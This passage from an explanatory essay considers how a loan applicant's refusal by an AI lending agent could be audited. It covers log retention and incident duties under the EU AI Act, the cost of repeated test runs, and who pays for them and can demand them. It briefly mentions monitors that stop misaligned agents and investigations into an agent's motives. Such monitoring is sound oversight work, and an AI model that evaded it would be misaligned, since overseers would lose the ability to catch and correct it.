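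Customers who rent a model can't secure everything on the list themselves. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells customers whose agent OpenAI has stopped to preserve their request identifiers, tool calls and application records, but those steps don't keep the model available. A lender would need a contract requiring the provider to keep the old version for as long as applicants might complain.

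The AI Act's minimum retention period is fairly short. Providers must keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, according to the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. A lender that uses its own agent under its own name would probably count as the provider, even if it rented the underlying model. CK's dispute over a phone contract lasted more than five years, so logs kept for six months would have been deleted long before it ended. But keeping complete financial records for years puts applicants' privacy at risk, and EU data protection law can limit how long a lender may keep them.

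The Act is stricter after a serious incident, such as a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must investigate, cooperate with the authorities, and inform them before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A lender that discovered a discriminatory postcode effect might therefore have to notify the authorities before repairing its agent. An annotated copy of *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as its starting date, but the article might not cover the lender's agent until later, for the same reason as Article 86.

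Of the items on the list, developers are most likely to resist outside access, because it exposes trade secrets and possibly their own mistakes. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows that outsiders can examine sensitive logs, but also that they depend heavily on the company's record-keeping.

### Who pays for the runs and who can demand them

Testing the applicant's refusal takes 400 full runs, 100 on her real file and 100 on each of three changed versions, plus 200 partial runs to resample one sentence. Suppose the lender turns down 5,000 of its 50,000 applicants a year. Testing every refusal would take 3 million runs, 60 times as many as it takes to decide all the applications. If only 50 people disputed their refusals, testing those would take 30,000 runs, fewer than the agent already performs in a year.

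It seems reasonable for the lender to pay to test disputed refusals and a random sample of the others, because it chose an agent that can reach different decisions on the same file and it benefits from the savings. An applicant for a small loan would rarely find it worth paying for hundreds of runs, so if applicants had to pay, most wrong refusals would go unchallenged.

A lender that pays for the tests should not also design them. It could try several replacement postcodes and report only the one that made no difference, or stop as soon as the results looked good. An independent auditor could choose the changes and the number of runs in advance, at the lender's expense. In investigations of an agent's motives, people's time may be the larger expense. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that too many false alarms would make this work infeasible, so developers also need monitors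 that raise few of them.

The applicant probably can't demand any of these runs herself. Articles 12 and 14 impose duties on providers but give her no right to have the agent tested. In the EU, her best chance may be a court or a data protection authority. If the court appointed an expert, as in CK's case, the expert could ask the lender to run the tests. In the United States, she could sue and ask the judge to order testing during discovery, when each side must give the other access to evidence. The judge would weigh the cost against what was at stake and might well refuse for one small loan.

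A regulator is in a better position to insist on tests, because a postcode effect concerns everyone in the area and one set of tests costs little by comparison. It can also compare lenders that use the same model. But an order to the lender may achieve little if the model's developer has already withdrawn the version that made the decisions, so the regulator would also need the power to make developers keep old versions available.
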